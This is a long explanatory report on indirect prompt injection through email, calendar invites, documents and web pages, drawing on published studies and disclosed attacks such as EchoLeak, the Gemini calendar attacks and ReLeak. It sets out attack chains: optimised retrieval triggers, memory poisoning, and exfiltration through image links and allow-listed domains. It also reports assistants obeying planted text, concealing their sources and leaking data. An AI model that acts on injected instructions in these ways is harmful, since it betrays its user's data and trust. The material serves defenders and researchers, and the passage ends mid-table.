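# Passive content ingestion: how email, calendars, documents and web pages can attack an AI assistant

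## How an assistant comes to read text its user never showed it

An AI assistant is a program built around a language model, which takes in text and produces more text. The first widely used assistants read only what their users typed to them. Many now also connect to a mailbox, a calendar, shared files and the web, so that they can sort messages or answer routine enquiries. To do this, they must read what other people have written. Passive content ingestion occurs when other people's content enters an assistant's input without the user opening it, pasting it or pointing to it.

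Some of this text may contain instructions, and a language model may carry them out regardless of who wrote them. Indirect prompt injection means planting instructions in content that an assistant will read while serving someone else, so that the assistant carries them out. The assistant doesn't have to malfunction to read a hostile email, because reading email is part of the job its makers gave it.

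### One sequence of text

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with its own number. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this process in Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant. Software translates the prompt into a list of numbers, the model produces more numbers one after another, and software turns those back into text. Apart from what it learned in training, the model has only that list to work from, so anything else an answer should take into account, such as today's date, a company rule or a document, has to be in the list.

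This single sequence, which the model reads when it produces its next output, is the context window. (Bolin uses the term for the maximum length of the sequence, counting input and output together. In common use it covers the text as well.)

Several people write parts of the text an assistant reads. The developer, the company or programmer who built the assistant, usually supplies the opening, a set of standing instructions called the system prompt. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, gives the example of a prompt that tells the model it is a helpful financial assistant and should be concise. Descriptions of the available tools also come near the start, followed by the user's request.

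The clearest example of these pieces sharing one sequence is the layout that OpenAI published for its gpt-oss models, which anyone can download and run. Each message consists of an opening marker, the name of a role, a second marker, the text and a closing marker. The next message starts immediately after. OpenAI's sample contains a system message with the date, a developer message that tells the model to answer in riddles and lists two functions for location and weather, and a user's question about the weather in San Francisco. A small software library turns all of it into one run of tokens, which ends with the opening of the assistant's message. The model continues from there.

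The sequence labels text by role. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's account of how its models should behave, names five roles (system, developer, user, assistant and tool) and gives each a level of authority. A developer's instruction outranks a user's, and text returned by a tool has no authority unless someone higher up has delegated some to it. OpenAI acknowledges in the same document that its production models do not yet fully match this description. The labels are also just tokens in the sequence. Training can teach a model to give them weight, but they do not separate one author's words from another's. David C writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, that current models enforce no security boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt, because they only predict the next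 token.

Even text labeled "user" may not have been written by the user. OpenAI defines that role as input from end users or a catch-all for other data the model should have, and Bolin notes that Codex puts a description of the user's working folder in it.

### Retrieval, tool calls and the loop

The developer and the user write only part of what the model reads. Much of the rest comes from retrieval, in which software finds material relevant to the request and copies it into the context. NIST describes applications that build a new context for each query from outside sources such as documents and web pages.

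Tool calls bring in more text. To search a user's mail, a language model, which has no direct access to the mailbox, writes text in an agreed format that names a search function and its inputs, such as a start date. The surrounding software recognises the format, runs the function and adds the result to the context. Tool calls can also have effects outside the conversation, such as sending a message or deleting a file.

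An assistant that uses tools runs in an agent loop. In Bolin's account, the software sends the prompt to the model, which returns either a final answer or a tool call. If it returns a tool call, the software carries it out, appends the output to the prompt and sends the whole thing back. The cycle repeats until the model produces a message for the user. One request can set off hundreds of tool calls.

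In this design, each new prompt begins with the previous one, word for word, and the history of earlier exchanges goes into the prompt for later ones. A stranger's sentence that enters at the third call is therefore still there at the thirtieth, and probably when the user asks another question, unless the software has shortened the history to save space.

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) contrasts agents with a bare language model, which it says a filter at each end can cover because the model takes one input and gives one output. That seems to overrate filters, since an attacker can rephrase a blocked sentence in endlessly many ways, as David C points out. But agents are still more exposed than bare models, because they keep state, make plans and use tools, each of which gives an attacker's words more time or more means to do damage.

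### Dana's week of mail

Dana, an invented user, buys parts for a small manufacturer. Her assistant can search her mailbox, open messages, save drafts and send mail. On Friday she asks it to summarise the week's mail and draft any replies that are due.

One of the week's messages comes from a supplier. Most of it is an ordinary question about a delivery date, but one sentence is an instruction for any AI assistant that handles the mailbox to gather Dana's recent messages about prices and send them to an address outside the firm. Dana does not know the message exists.

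1. The assistant's software assembles the context from the system prompt, the tool descriptions and Dana's request. So far every word comes from the developer or from Dana.
2. The model produces a tool call: find all messages received since Monday.
3. The software runs the search with Dana's access rights and appends a list of senders and subject lines. Strangers wrote some of those subject lines, so third-party text is already in the context.
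4. The model produces more tool calls, this time for the full messages.
5. The software fetches them and appends their text. The supplier's sentence is now in the context, somewhere between a colleague's note about Thursday's meeting and a trade newsletter.
6. The software sends the entire sequence back to the model for its next output.

At that last step the context looks like this:

| Part of the context, in order | Who wrote it | How it got there |
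|---|---|---|
| System prompt and tool descriptions | The developer | Software adds them to every request |
| The request for a summary and drafts | Dana | She typed it |
| Calls to search and open mail | The model | Software copies the model's output back in |
| A colleague's note | Someone at Dana's firm | The mail tool returned it |
| The supplier's message, stray sentence included | A stranger | The mail tool returned it |

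The assistant receives the colleague's note and the supplier's message through the same tool and under the same role. The role label doesn't show any difference in how much Dana trusts the two senders.

No harm has happened yet. The model may next write a summary that omits the supplier's stray sentence or warns Dana about it. It may also make a tool call that searches for messages about prices. Nothing in the call shows the software receiving it whether Dana's request or the supplier's sentence prompted the search, because the call has the same form either way.

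The example is invented but realistic. *Indirect Prompt Injection* (2025), a blog post, traces a nearly identical request, for a summary of unread mail and a to-do list, and describes the user's instruction and the emails as reaching the model in a single block of text. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to answer overnight email, and an attacker whose message leads the agent to find and share the user's bank statements. OpenAI advises people to give narrow instructions, because a broad one, such as to review the mail and take whatever action is needed, makes it easier for hidden text to mislead the model. Dana's request is narrower than that, but drafting replies still properly involves looking things up in her mail and writing to outsiders, which is most of what the supplier's sentence would require.

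### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

Dana is the user, and the developer is whoever built the assistant she uses. A third party is anyone else whose words reach the assistant's context, here Dana's colleagues, the newsletter's editor and the supplier. An attacker is someone who writes or alters such words to turn the assistant against its user. Most third parties are not attackers, and the supplier may be innocent too, if someone else has broken into its mail account.

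When the term "prompt injection" came into use in 2022, the attacker was generally the user. This is direct prompt injection, which NIST defines as the main user supplying instructions that the application appends to more trusted ones, such as the system prompt. In OpenAI's example, a car dealer authorises a sales chatbot to offer deals from a catalogue, and a customer tells it to disregard its instructions and sell a car for one dollar, which would lose the dealer money if the chatbot complied.

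*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term indirect prompt injection for attacks in which someone other than the user writes the prompt. The researchers built a mock assistant that could search, fetch web pages, read and send email, consult an address book and keep notes. Its tools returned only content they had prepared, and it had no access to real systems. In the demonstration closest to Dana's case, instructions in an incoming email made the assistant read the address book and forward the email to the contacts in it, whose own assistants might then read it. The researchers also tested Microsoft's Bing Chat, which could read whatever page was open in the Edge browser, and steered it with instructions in a part of the page that visitors don't see.

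These demonstrations show that the attack can work, but they don't measure how often it does, and the researchers call their observations about the models' autonomy qualitative. Even at the time, injections aimed at the code-completion tool GitHub Copilot lost much of their effect inside larger programs. Greshake and colleagues call delivery "passive" when the attacker leaves text on a web page for a search to find, and "active" when the attacker sends it by email. These terms can mislead because they describe what the attacker does. For Dana, both are passive ingestion, since she does nothing with the text in either case.

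Direct and indirect injection require different kinds of access. A direct attacker must be able to query the model, according to NIST, while an indirect attacker needs only to control something the model will later read. David C gives the example of a job applicant who, without accessing the recruiter's system, hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's software to approve it for interview.

Pasted text is an intermediate case. OpenAI describes a user who copies a web article on productivity into the chat, unaware that its last line asks the assistant to search the user's email for social security numbers and forward them. A third party wrote the line, but it arrives inside the user's own message. The user could have read the line before pasting it, whereas Dana never had the supplier's message in front of her.

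Jailbreaking is different, though people often confuse the two. A jailbreak is an attempt to get round the limits on what a model will produce, for example by having it play a character to whom the limits supposedly do not apply. NIST classes it as a direct attack by the user. The categories overlap, because an attacker can also plant jailbreak text on a page. Greshake and colleagues found that Bing Chat ended the session when a user typed such text, but the attack worked when similar text came in indirectly.

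A jailbreak is typically an attempt to get output that the model's maker does not want anyone to have. The supplier's sentence is a request for a mail search and an email, tasks the assistant does for Dana every day, and it is objectionable only because of who wrote it. OpenAI traces requests for forbidden content and injections in online data to the same root cause, that the model may follow the wrong instruction. That may well be right, but a model can reliably refuse to explain how to build a weapon and still not have learned to refuse the supplier.

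### Phishing and malware

OpenAI calls prompt injection a form of social engineering and compares it with phishing, the fraudulent email that tricks people into handing over a password or a payment. Both attacks use words to mislead a reader, but in phishing that reader is a person. Dana would have to open the message, believe it and then click or type something, and at each point she might notice an odd address or remember her training. The supplier's sentence can mislead the assistant without Dana doing any of this, and she may only ever see the summary.

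The supplier's email contains prose, so a scanner that looks for malicious code would find none. Malware has to get code to run on the victim's machine, through an opened attachment or a flaw in a program, but here the only software that runs is the assistant and its own tools, working normally. Greshake and colleagues nevertheless compare processing retrieved text to executing arbitrary code, with the model in place of the computer. Anyone who can write an email can attempt the attack, which they say takes less technical skill than earlier attacks on machine-learning systems and almost no knowledge of the model.

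David C prefers to compare the assistant to a "confused deputy", an older idea from computer security. A confused deputy is a program with special privileges that someone without them induces to act on their behalf. The supplier cannot search Dana's mailbox or send mail in her name, but her assistant can, because she gave it access. David C advises designers to judge the possible damage by asking what the attacker could do with direct control of the assistant's tools.

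## The routes in: email, calendars, shared documents and web pages

Dana's assistant read the supplier's message because it had arrived in the week she asked about. The ingestion was passive because software selected the text for the task Dana gave it. If she had pasted the message into the chat, uploaded it or sent a link to it, she would have selected it herself.

Links and uploads are borderline cases of passive ingestion. Someone who gives an assistant a link to a tutorial has chosen the page but probably hasn't read all of it, and the page's owner can change it at any time. If the assistant follows a link from that page to another, the user didn't choose the second page. Whether the user chose the content matters mostly for advice, because telling people to check what they give an assistant may help with an uploaded report but won't help with a message they don't know they have.

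### What each channel lets in

| Channel | Who can write to it | What makes the assistant read it | What the assistant may receive that a person does not see | How long it stays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email and attachments | Anyone who has the address | A question about the mail, a scheduled summary, or software that processes each message on arrival | Invisible text, long quoted threads, attachments nobody has opened | Until someone deletes it; replies and forwards carry copies |
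| Calendar invitations | Anyone who has the address, unless the settings keep strangers out | A question about the schedule, or a daily briefing | The whole title and description, where the calendar shows a few words | Until someone deletes the event, which may outlast the email that brought it |
| Shared documents and comments | Anyone who may edit or comment, or who can share a file with the user | A search across the user's files, or a task that draws on the document | Hidden text, resolved comments | As long as the file exists, and sometimes in new files made from it |
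| Web pages and search results | Anyone who can publish a page or post on someone else's | A web search, or a question about the page open in the browser | Text in the page's code that the browser does not display | Until someone changes the page; search engines may keep copies |

An assistant can keep reading new content because of an instruction the user gave once and then forgot. Heil (2026), in *When Your AI Assistant Follows the Wrong Instructions*, imagines a new finance chief who asks Microsoft's Copilot Cowork to summarise the top ten newsletters from a private Gmail account every morning. From then on, the newsletters' publishers and anyone who breaks into their systems can put text into the assistant's context every day.

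Google Calendar can add invitations from everyone, only from known senders, or only after the user responds by email. Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, assume that most people keep the default. They note Google's warning that the known-senders option may reveal to senders that they are not in the user's contacts, which could discourage people from choosing it. The option also would not stop invitations from a colleague or a former friend.

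A mail filter may not protect the calendar. A Sublime Security engineer explains in Zorz (2026), *Quarantined, but still on your calendar*, that email and calendar run on different protocols, so a security product can quarantine the message while the event stays on the calendar. The invitations in that article carry ordinary phishing links meant for people, and the security company Check Point counted more than 740,000 such emails in the first two weeks of October 2026. An assistant that summarises the day would read the leftover events too.

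One request can draw on several channels. According to Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, Microsoft 365 Copilot reads a user's email, chats and documents on SharePoint (Microsoft's file-sharing service) into the same context window, so a question about a project may bring up an outsider's email next to a colleague's plan. The list of channels is still growing. Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *Hackers could use poisoned WhatsApp and Slack notifications* that the security company SafeBreach got instructions into Google's Gemini assistant through notifications on an Android phone.

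### Text that people do not see

A mail program or browser uses the formatting codes in a file to display its text on the screen. The software that feeds a language model usually extracts the text and drops most of the formatting, so formatting that hides words on the screen doesn't hide them from the model. White text on a white background is invisible to a human reader, but the model receives the same tokens as it would for black text. Words outside the visible area, or in fields that the program doesn't display, can reach the model in the same way.

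Hidden text was used to manipulate software before language models existed. Walsh (2026), in *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years*, recalls that website owners once used white-on-white text to climb the search rankings, and notes that the technique has now appeared in a US court filing. Criminals use it too. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, describes messages designed to work on both the human reader and the assistant.

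A program that strips out text invisible to people would probably stop the crudest attempts. It would not have helped Dana, because the supplier's sentence was visible in a message she never opened.

Hidden text matters more in documents that people open. *Context Collapse, Part 3* (2026), a post by the researcher Håkon Måløy on the blog En Klype Salt, describes an attack on Copilot for Word, Microsoft's writing assistant. An employee downloads a market analysis containing hidden instructions and uses it as source material for a financial report. Copilot alters figures in the report and copies the hidden instructions into it. When a colleague later bases another report on the first one, Copilot does the same to the new report, even without the original document. By then the instructions are in a file that a trusted co-worker wrote, so checking where the file came from would wrongly suggest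 that it is safe.

Måløy reported the attack to Microsoft on 6 March 2026. A change in April blocked his original wording, but within days he reproduced the behaviour with a different task. In July Microsoft moved the product to a newer model, and a day later the attack worked again on the newest model then available. He published on 28 July, when there was no robust fix, and withheld the prompts.

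### A planted message must first be selected

A mailbox may hold tens of thousands of messages, but the assistant puts only a handful of them into its context, so a planted message can affect the assistant only if it is among that handful.

How hard this is for the attacker depends on how the software searches. Dana's assistant requested everything since Monday, so the supplier only had to write that week. If she had asked how her firm handles late deliveries, the software would probably have searched by meaning. In such a search, an embedding model turns each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, and texts on similar subjects get vectors that point in similar directions. The software also embeds the question, ranks the stored texts by cosine similarity (how closely two vectors align, from −1 to 1) and passes the top few to the language model.

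Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* that most earlier experiments skipped the retrieval step, for instance by putting the malicious text in the latest email and having the user ask about that email. They tested retrieval on 11 standard document collections, the largest with 8.8 million documents, taking 100 questions from each and planting one malicious text per question. Without special preparation, the planted text never reached the top five results.

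Their solution was to divide the text in two. The *attack fragment* holds the instructions. The *trigger fragment*, a short run of tokens in front of it, exists only to get the whole thing retrieved. If *q* is the user's question, *a* the attack fragment, *x* the trigger fragment and *E* the embedding model, the attacker looks for the *x* that maximises

sim(*E*(*q*), *E*(*x* + *a*)),

where *x* + *a* means the one followed by the other. The attacker in this model cannot see the other documents or the inner workings of *E*, but can submit text to *E* and get vectors back, as any paying customer of an embedding service can.

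The search for *x* uses the cross-entropy method, an established optimisation technique. It starts with every token equally likely at every position, draws 5,000 random candidates and scores them. It then raises the probability of the tokens that occur in the highest-scoring fifth and draws again. Thirty rounds cost about $0.21 per question with OpenAI's embedding model.

On seven of the collections, five to ten tokens were enough for near-perfect retrieval. Two harder ones, MS MARCO and ArguAna, needed around 15 tokens for retrieval rates that were typically above 80%. The strongest earlier method, which repeats the user's question in front of the attack, reached only about 20% on ArguAna. Success depended on how closely the fifth-best genuine document matched the question, while the size of the collection made no visible difference. An attacker therefore has an easier time when the genuine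 emails in a mailbox match the question poorly.

Chang and colleagues then ran the whole chain on the Enron corpus, a public archive of real company email. They took one employee's mail, had a model write ten questions that the employee might plausibly ask, and planted one email per question. The assistants ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. In the variant that combined the trigger fragment with the question itself, retrieval was almost always successful, but what happened next varied a great deal:

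- A single assistant sent a phishing link to all the user's contacts in 98% of runs.
- It ran a malicious program in only 2%.
- In a system of several cooperating agents, where one agent writes or runs code on request from another, the program ran in 80% and copied out the user's SSH keys, the files that give access to other computers.

The researchers suggest that the agent running the code treated it as coming from a trusted teammate and never saw the email.

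These results show that retrieval is a weaker barrier than the first test implied, though the attacker needs to know quite a lot, because the trigger fragment is made for a particular question and embedding model. Fragments built on a small Qwen model worked only 10% of the time against OpenAI's model, while those built on OpenAI's worked 74% of the time on average against other models. For common questions, guessing may be enough. In the Enron test, an email that simply repeated the question was retrieved every time for three of the four single-assistant goals, so the optimised tokens added less there than on the benchmarks. The researchers did not test systems that combine search by meaning with keyword search or re-rank the results with a second model, and they acknowledge that either might reduce the attack's success.

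### Calendar invitations and Gemini

An attacker can easily get an assistant to retrieve a calendar invitation. The sender chooses the event's date, and when the user asks what is on this week, the assistant retrieves that week's events. Nassi and colleagues used this method against three versions of Gemini (the website, the mobile app and Google Assistant) in early 2025, working only on their own accounts and devices.

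In most of their attacks, the attacker sends an invitation with instructions in its title, and the user then asks Gemini about upcoming events. Gemini has a central model, the orchestrator, that plans the work and hands parts of it to specialised agents for calendar, mail, home devices and the phone. To contain attacks, only the orchestrator may start an agent, and each agent's context is private. But the calendar agent has to return its output, which includes the event titles, so the instructions reach the orchestrator. In many of the demonstrations, the instructions were to wait for the user's next ordinary reply, such as a thank-you, before acting. The orchestrator then started a different agent, unrelated to the calendar.

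The paper lists 14 scenarios in five classes:

- Short-term context poisoning affects one conversation. Gemini read out abuse to the user or recommended an investment, and the researchers argue that the same method would serve for phishing.
- Long-term memory poisoning plants a false or slanted note that lasts. Here they rely on an earlier demonstration by the security researcher Johann Rehberger.
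- Tool misuse stays within the agent that read the text. Gemini deleted a calendar event or added one.
- Automatic agent invocation crosses to another agent. Gemini opened a window, switched on a boiler and turned on lights in a flat.
- Automatic app invocation launches other programs on an Android phone. Gemini started a file download, gave away the phone's approximate location, joined a Zoom call that streamed the user's video, and sent meeting titles and an email's subject line to an outside server. The researchers also reason that the last of these could become a worm, which would spread by mailing itself to the victim's contacts.

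The paper scores each scenario for likelihood and impact, using a method adapted from car security, and rates 73% of the threats high to critical, although its own list has ten such scenarios out of fourteen, or 71%. The ratings are judgements about the skill, equipment and knowledge an attacker needs. The paper shows that a very widely used product followed instructions in the title of a stranger's calendar event and moved things in a real home, but how reliably it did so is unknown because the paper doesn't report the number of attempts and successes.

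The researchers told Google on 22 February 2025. In its reply, printed in the paper, Google calls the scenarios theoretical, although the researchers had filmed the attacks. Google also says that Gemini now asks the user to confirm sensitive actions, treats suspicious links more strictly, and uses classifiers to filter out malicious instructions. Google says it reran the original prompts along with many variations and found that the defences held. This is somewhat encouraging, but Google did the testing itself.

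### Success rates by channel

*LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026) tests a different assistant and provides the counts that the Gemini study lacks. The researchers installed OpenClaw, an agent that runs on the user's own computer, on a rented server. They gave it test accounts for Gmail, WhatsApp, Telegram and Slack, a web browser, a folder of invented personal files and a cryptocurrency wallet with a small real balance. They ran 169 attacks across seven channels with each of five language models. The attacks had five goals: finding wallet files and emailing out the results, switching off the firewall, running a downloaded script, forwarding a summary of the inbox, and transferring cryptocurrency. An attack counted as successful only if the planted text influenced the agent and the agent achieved the goal.

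| Channel (attacks per model) | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5.3-Codex | GLM-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group chats (15) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Email (50) | 2% | 6% | 20% | 6% | 12% |
| Local document (50) | 0% | 12% | 34% | 50% | 30% |
| Code repository (4) | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Web tutorial (50) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| All (169) | 10.7% | 16.6% | 27.2% | 27.8% | 29.6% |

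The group-chat row reflects a design decision in OpenClaw, which added messages from anyone in the group to the context under the role "user", the same role as the owner's own requests, while emails and files arrived as tool results. An attacker in the group only had to address the agent. Fifteen of the 18 attacks that succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 came through group chat, so most of that model's remaining exposure was due to the software around it.

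The email row is closest to Dana's case. The user asks the agent to check the five most recent emails and reply, and one of them is from the attacker. Across all the models, 23 of 250 attempts succeeded, about 9%. An attacker can send as many emails as they like, so even the 2% success rate against Claude Opus 4.6 is hardly safe.

The document and tutorial rows are not strictly passive ingestion, because the user named the file or gave the link. In the document attacks, the user also told the agent to complete the to-do list in the file, so an extra item was hard to tell from the real task. That may be why attacks through documents succeeded much more often than attacks through email against three of the models. It can't be the whole explanation, because the user also asked the agent to follow the steps in the web tutorial, and that attack never worked on four of the models. The repository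 attacks instead relied on code that ran as soon as the agent imported the package.

The figures are rough because Zhao and colleagues report one set of runs without confidence intervals, and four repository attacks are too few for a meaningful percentage. They chose their ten reusable prompt templates from 77 after pilot runs, which may have raised the rates. On the other hand, an attacker who adapted to each model could probably succeed more often than any fixed template. They also tested a defence that screens incoming text and checks each tool call against a set of rules. With GPT-5.3-Codex, it stopped every attack and held up only 9 of 899 tool calls on ordinary tasks, but they had written some of the rules with these attacks in mind and don't claim that it works generally.

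### From one session into the next

A malicious email left in the mailbox can affect the assistant again, but only if the assistant retrieves it again. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) classifies the Gemini calendar attack as having this kind of persistence. Its instructions may take effect whenever the user asks about their events, but they are not guaranteed to. Instructions stored in the assistant's memory persist more reliably.

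Many assistants now keep notes between conversations. Microsoft's *AI recommendation poisoning* (2026) lists what they store: personal preferences, details of past projects and contacts, and explicit rules such as always to answer formally. The software brings these notes into later conversations, and the assistant saves new ones with a tool call, much as it would search the mail. Suppose the supplier's message had contained an instruction to remember that Dana prefers this supplier's quotes. The attack would go like this:

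1. The assistant reads the message while summarising the week's mail.
2. The model makes a tool call that saves the preference.
3. The conversation ends, and Dana deletes the message.
4. A month later she asks for a comparison of three quotes, and the software puts the saved note into the new context.

By the fourth step, the sentence is mixed in with facts that Dana supplied herself, and unless the software recorded where each note came from, neither she nor the model can tell that it came from the supplier. MITRE, the American non-profit that catalogues attack techniques, covers this in its entry *AI Agent Context Poisoning*, along with a simpler variety in which planted text stays in a single conversation thread.

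The delay helps the attacker in other ways. According to Microsoft's *Guarding AI memory* (2026), an attacker who can use memory can build up an attack over time instead of having to succeed within a single prompt. The harmful action then happens away from the text that caused it, where defences are often weaker and investigators have less evidence. Software often writes memories in the background, when the user isn't there to approve them.

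PointGuard AI's *CoSnitch Makes Copilot Leak Data and Remember Attackers*, a security vendor's summary of a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot, describes hidden instructions in content that the user asked Copilot to summarise. The instructions led Copilot to save the attacker's guidance, which could influence later conversations. Changing a password or ending a session may not remove the saved guidance. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* covers similar work by the security company Forcepoint, in which an agent stores hidden text from a web page as a fact and trusts it weeks later in an unrelated task.

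Agents that run all the time have the same weakness in a simpler form. Niu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens*, examined OpenClaw and two related platforms, which keep their memory in ordinary text files. Each time a platform starts, it reloads these files and treats them as authoritative without checking for tampering. In 406 test tasks, between 20% and 70% of attacks succeeded, depending on the platform and model. That range covers malicious add-ons and credential leaks as well as memory attacks.

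## What makes an attack zero-click

Dana did nothing with the supplier's message, but the assistant read it only because she asked for a summary of her mail. An attack through that message would be zero-click only if her request doesn't count as a user action.

An attack is zero-click if it doesn't need the victim to do anything directed at the attacker's content between its arrival and the harm. Opening the attacker's email, following a link in it and asking the assistant about it are all directed at the content. Dana's question about what came in this week doesn't count, because Dana would have asked it even if the supplier had never written.

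EchoLeak, a 2025 attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, required the victim to use Copilot. Popular accounts often overstate how little the victim had to do. United Nations University's *The Silent Threat Lurking in Microsoft 365 Copilot* says traditional attacks need the victim to click, download or type something, and that EchoLeak removed this requirement entirely. The Next Web likewise says EchoLeak needed no user interaction.

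### From a clicked link to no request at all

At one end of the scale, the victim clicks a link that the attacker made. *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) describes one such attack, which the security company Varonis found in Copilot's enterprise search and disclosed in June 2026. The link led to a real Microsoft address, and Copilot treated text at the end of the address as a prompt as soon as the page opened. The prompt made Copilot search the victim's mailbox and put an email's subject line, which may include a security code, into the address of an image. When the browser requested the image, the subject line reached the attacker's server through Bing. The victim typed nothing and might have noticed only an odd-looking answer.

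Microsoft and the US National Vulnerability Database disagreed about whether the SearchLeak attack required the victim to do anything. According to Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails* (2026), Microsoft gave it a severity score of 6.5 out of 10, citing the user interaction it required, while the database scored it 7.5, having judged that it required none. Microsoft's reading fits the definition of zero-click better, since the victim had to click a link the attacker wrote. However, the link pointed to a Microsoft domain and got past the usual phishing filters, so a careful person could easily have clicked it.

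Counting the victim's actions doesn't settle whether an attack is zero-click either. Reprompt, an earlier attack by the same researcher on the consumer version of Copilot, also began with a click. Cloud Security Alliance's *Reprompt* calls it fundamentally different from EchoLeak, partly because the user doesn't have to enter a prompt. Both attacks need one action from the victim, but the Reprompt victim clicks on something the attacker made, while the EchoLeak victim only types a question of their own.

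It is less obvious whether an attack is zero-click when the user asks about a document. *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* (Lahav, 2026) demonstrates an attack that starts when a user asks Copilot about a malicious document. The attacker then gets a live channel into the conversation and can send prompts, read the answers and decide what to ask next. ChatMate is not zero-click by this definition because the user pointed the assistant at the attacker's file, even though nobody clicked a suspicious link. It would be zero-click if Copilot had come across the same file while answering a question about something else.

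In EchoLeak and its 2026 successor, ReLeak, the victim asks an ordinary work question, and the software retrieves an email the attacker planted. Whether this counts as zero-click is debatable. Reddy and Gujral (2025) explicitly assume in *EchoLeak* that the victim uses Copilot at least occasionally, for example to summarise recent emails. Someone who never uses it is safe from the attack, and the attacker cannot choose when the attack happens. EchoLeak therefore falls short of the usual standard in phone security, where the term was common before AI assistants existed and a zero-click attack typically works as soon as the message arrives.

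The name "zero-click" still seems right, mainly because staff training can hardly prevent these attacks. A company can teach its staff to avoid strange links, but it bought the assistant so that they would ask it questions. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, writes that, to the knowledge of the team that found it, no user behaviour or administrator's setting could have prevented the attack. A zero-click attack is not certain to work, however, because nothing happens until someone asks a question that brings up the planted text, and perhaps nobody will.

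At the far end of the scale, the assistant acts without the user asking anything at the time. The daily newsletter summary works this way, and so does a proactive agent, which decides when to look at the user's information and offer help. These examples are closest to the phone case because the attacker doesn't have to wait for the user to ask a question.

### Four links

An attack that steals data through an assistant has four links:

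1. Delivery: the attacker's text reaches a place the assistant can read.
2. Retrieval: software copies the text into the context window.
3. Obedience: the model acts on the instructions in it.
4. Exit: private data reaches a place the attacker can read.

Attacks that need a click from the victim can need it at different stages. In SearchLeak, opening a link put the attacker's text directly into the prompt, so one click accomplished both delivery and retrieval. An early version of EchoLeak needed a click to send the data out.

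The chance that one attempt succeeds is a product, in which each factor assumes that the earlier links held:

P(success) = P(delivery) × P(retrieval | delivery) × P(obedience | retrieval) × P(exit | obedience)

An attack always fails if one factor is zero, but if that factor is merely small, the attacker can try again. LivePI reports a 2% success rate for email attacks on the most resistant model. At that rate, fifty independent attempts would have about a 64% chance (1 − 0.98⁵⁰) of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, because a model that ignores one message will probably ignore a near copy, but an attacker can vary the message.

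### EchoLeak, link by link

Aim Labs, the research department of the security company Aim Security, found EchoLeak in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft. EchoLeak is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software flaws. Although outsiders can't query Microsoft 365 Copilot, they can write to employees who use it.

The attacker could deliver the instructions in one email from any address. Microsoft used a classifier, a program meant to catch planted instructions before they reach the model, but it missed the email because the instructions read like a request to the employee and never mentioned an AI. Ravia considers such emails inherently hard to detect, though not impossible.

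Copilot then had to retrieve the email when the employee asked a question. In a search by meaning, a short email has a single vector, so only questions close to that vector retrieve it. To match more questions, an attacker can send many emails, or one very long email that the software splits into chunks, each with its own vector. Aim Labs chose the long email and divided it into sections on common office subjects, such as onboarding and leave, with the same instructions in every section. Copilot retrieved it for questions on various topics, though Ravia gives no rate. The team didn't know which embedding model Copilot used, so it couldn't tune the text to the model. Copilot apparently had no safeguard at this step, since it put a stranger's email into the same context as internal files.

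The instructions told Copilot to put the most sensitive information in its context into a web address, and it did. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", meaning that text from an untrusted source makes the model use trusted data without the user's consent. Copilot normally cites its sources, which might have alerted the employee, but the email included an instruction not to mention it, which Copilot followed.

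Most of Microsoft's protection was at the exit, and Aim Labs worked through several versions to get past it:

1. The first version put the data into a link in Copilot's answer. Copilot removed links to outside sites, but its filter did not recognise every way of writing a link in Markdown, the formatting notation Copilot uses. The employee still had to click, so this was a one-click attack.
2. The second used an image, which a browser loads without a click. The filter had the same gap for images. But the page also had a content security policy, a list of domains from which the browser may load them, and the attacker's domain was not on the list.
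3. The third went through SharePoint, which was on the list and had a function that fetched outside addresses. It worked only if the employee had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site.
4. The last used a Teams service that was also on the list and fetched outside addresses without any invitation. The attacker's server recorded the request, with the data in it.

Only the last version was a working zero-click attack. Reddy and Gujral report that Microsoft made a first fix in April 2025 and a full fix in May, and that publication followed on 11 June. Microsoft applied the fix on its own servers, and Ravia reports that the company confirmed no customers were affected.

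Writers disagree about how new EchoLeak was. Reddy and Gujral write that people had largely considered such attacks theoretical. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI security, called it an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products, in which an assistant puts private data into a link. The new part was probably that the complete chain worked without a click in a widely used office product.

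### ReLeak: one way in, three ways out

Cato Networks bought Aim Security in September 2025, and the research team became Cato AI Labs. On 3 December 2026, the team published three more zero-click attack chains against Copilot. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) presents them as a sequel to EchoLeak.

The first three links are the same in each chain. An email with hidden instructions arrives and stays unread. The employee asks Copilot an ordinary work question, and the software retrieves the email. Copilot then follows the instructions, using the employee's access rights. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Microsoft's protections against planted instructions blocked none of the three. *ReLeak* (Nexo Causal, 2026) similarly divides the attack into retrieval, interpretation of the attacker's instructions and disclosure, but assumes delivery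 has already happened.

The chains differ only in their exits:

| Exit | How the data left | Number | Microsoft's fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images through Bing | The browser loaded an image in Copilot's answer, and Bing passed the data in its address to an outside server | CVE-2026-124115 | 15 November 2026 |
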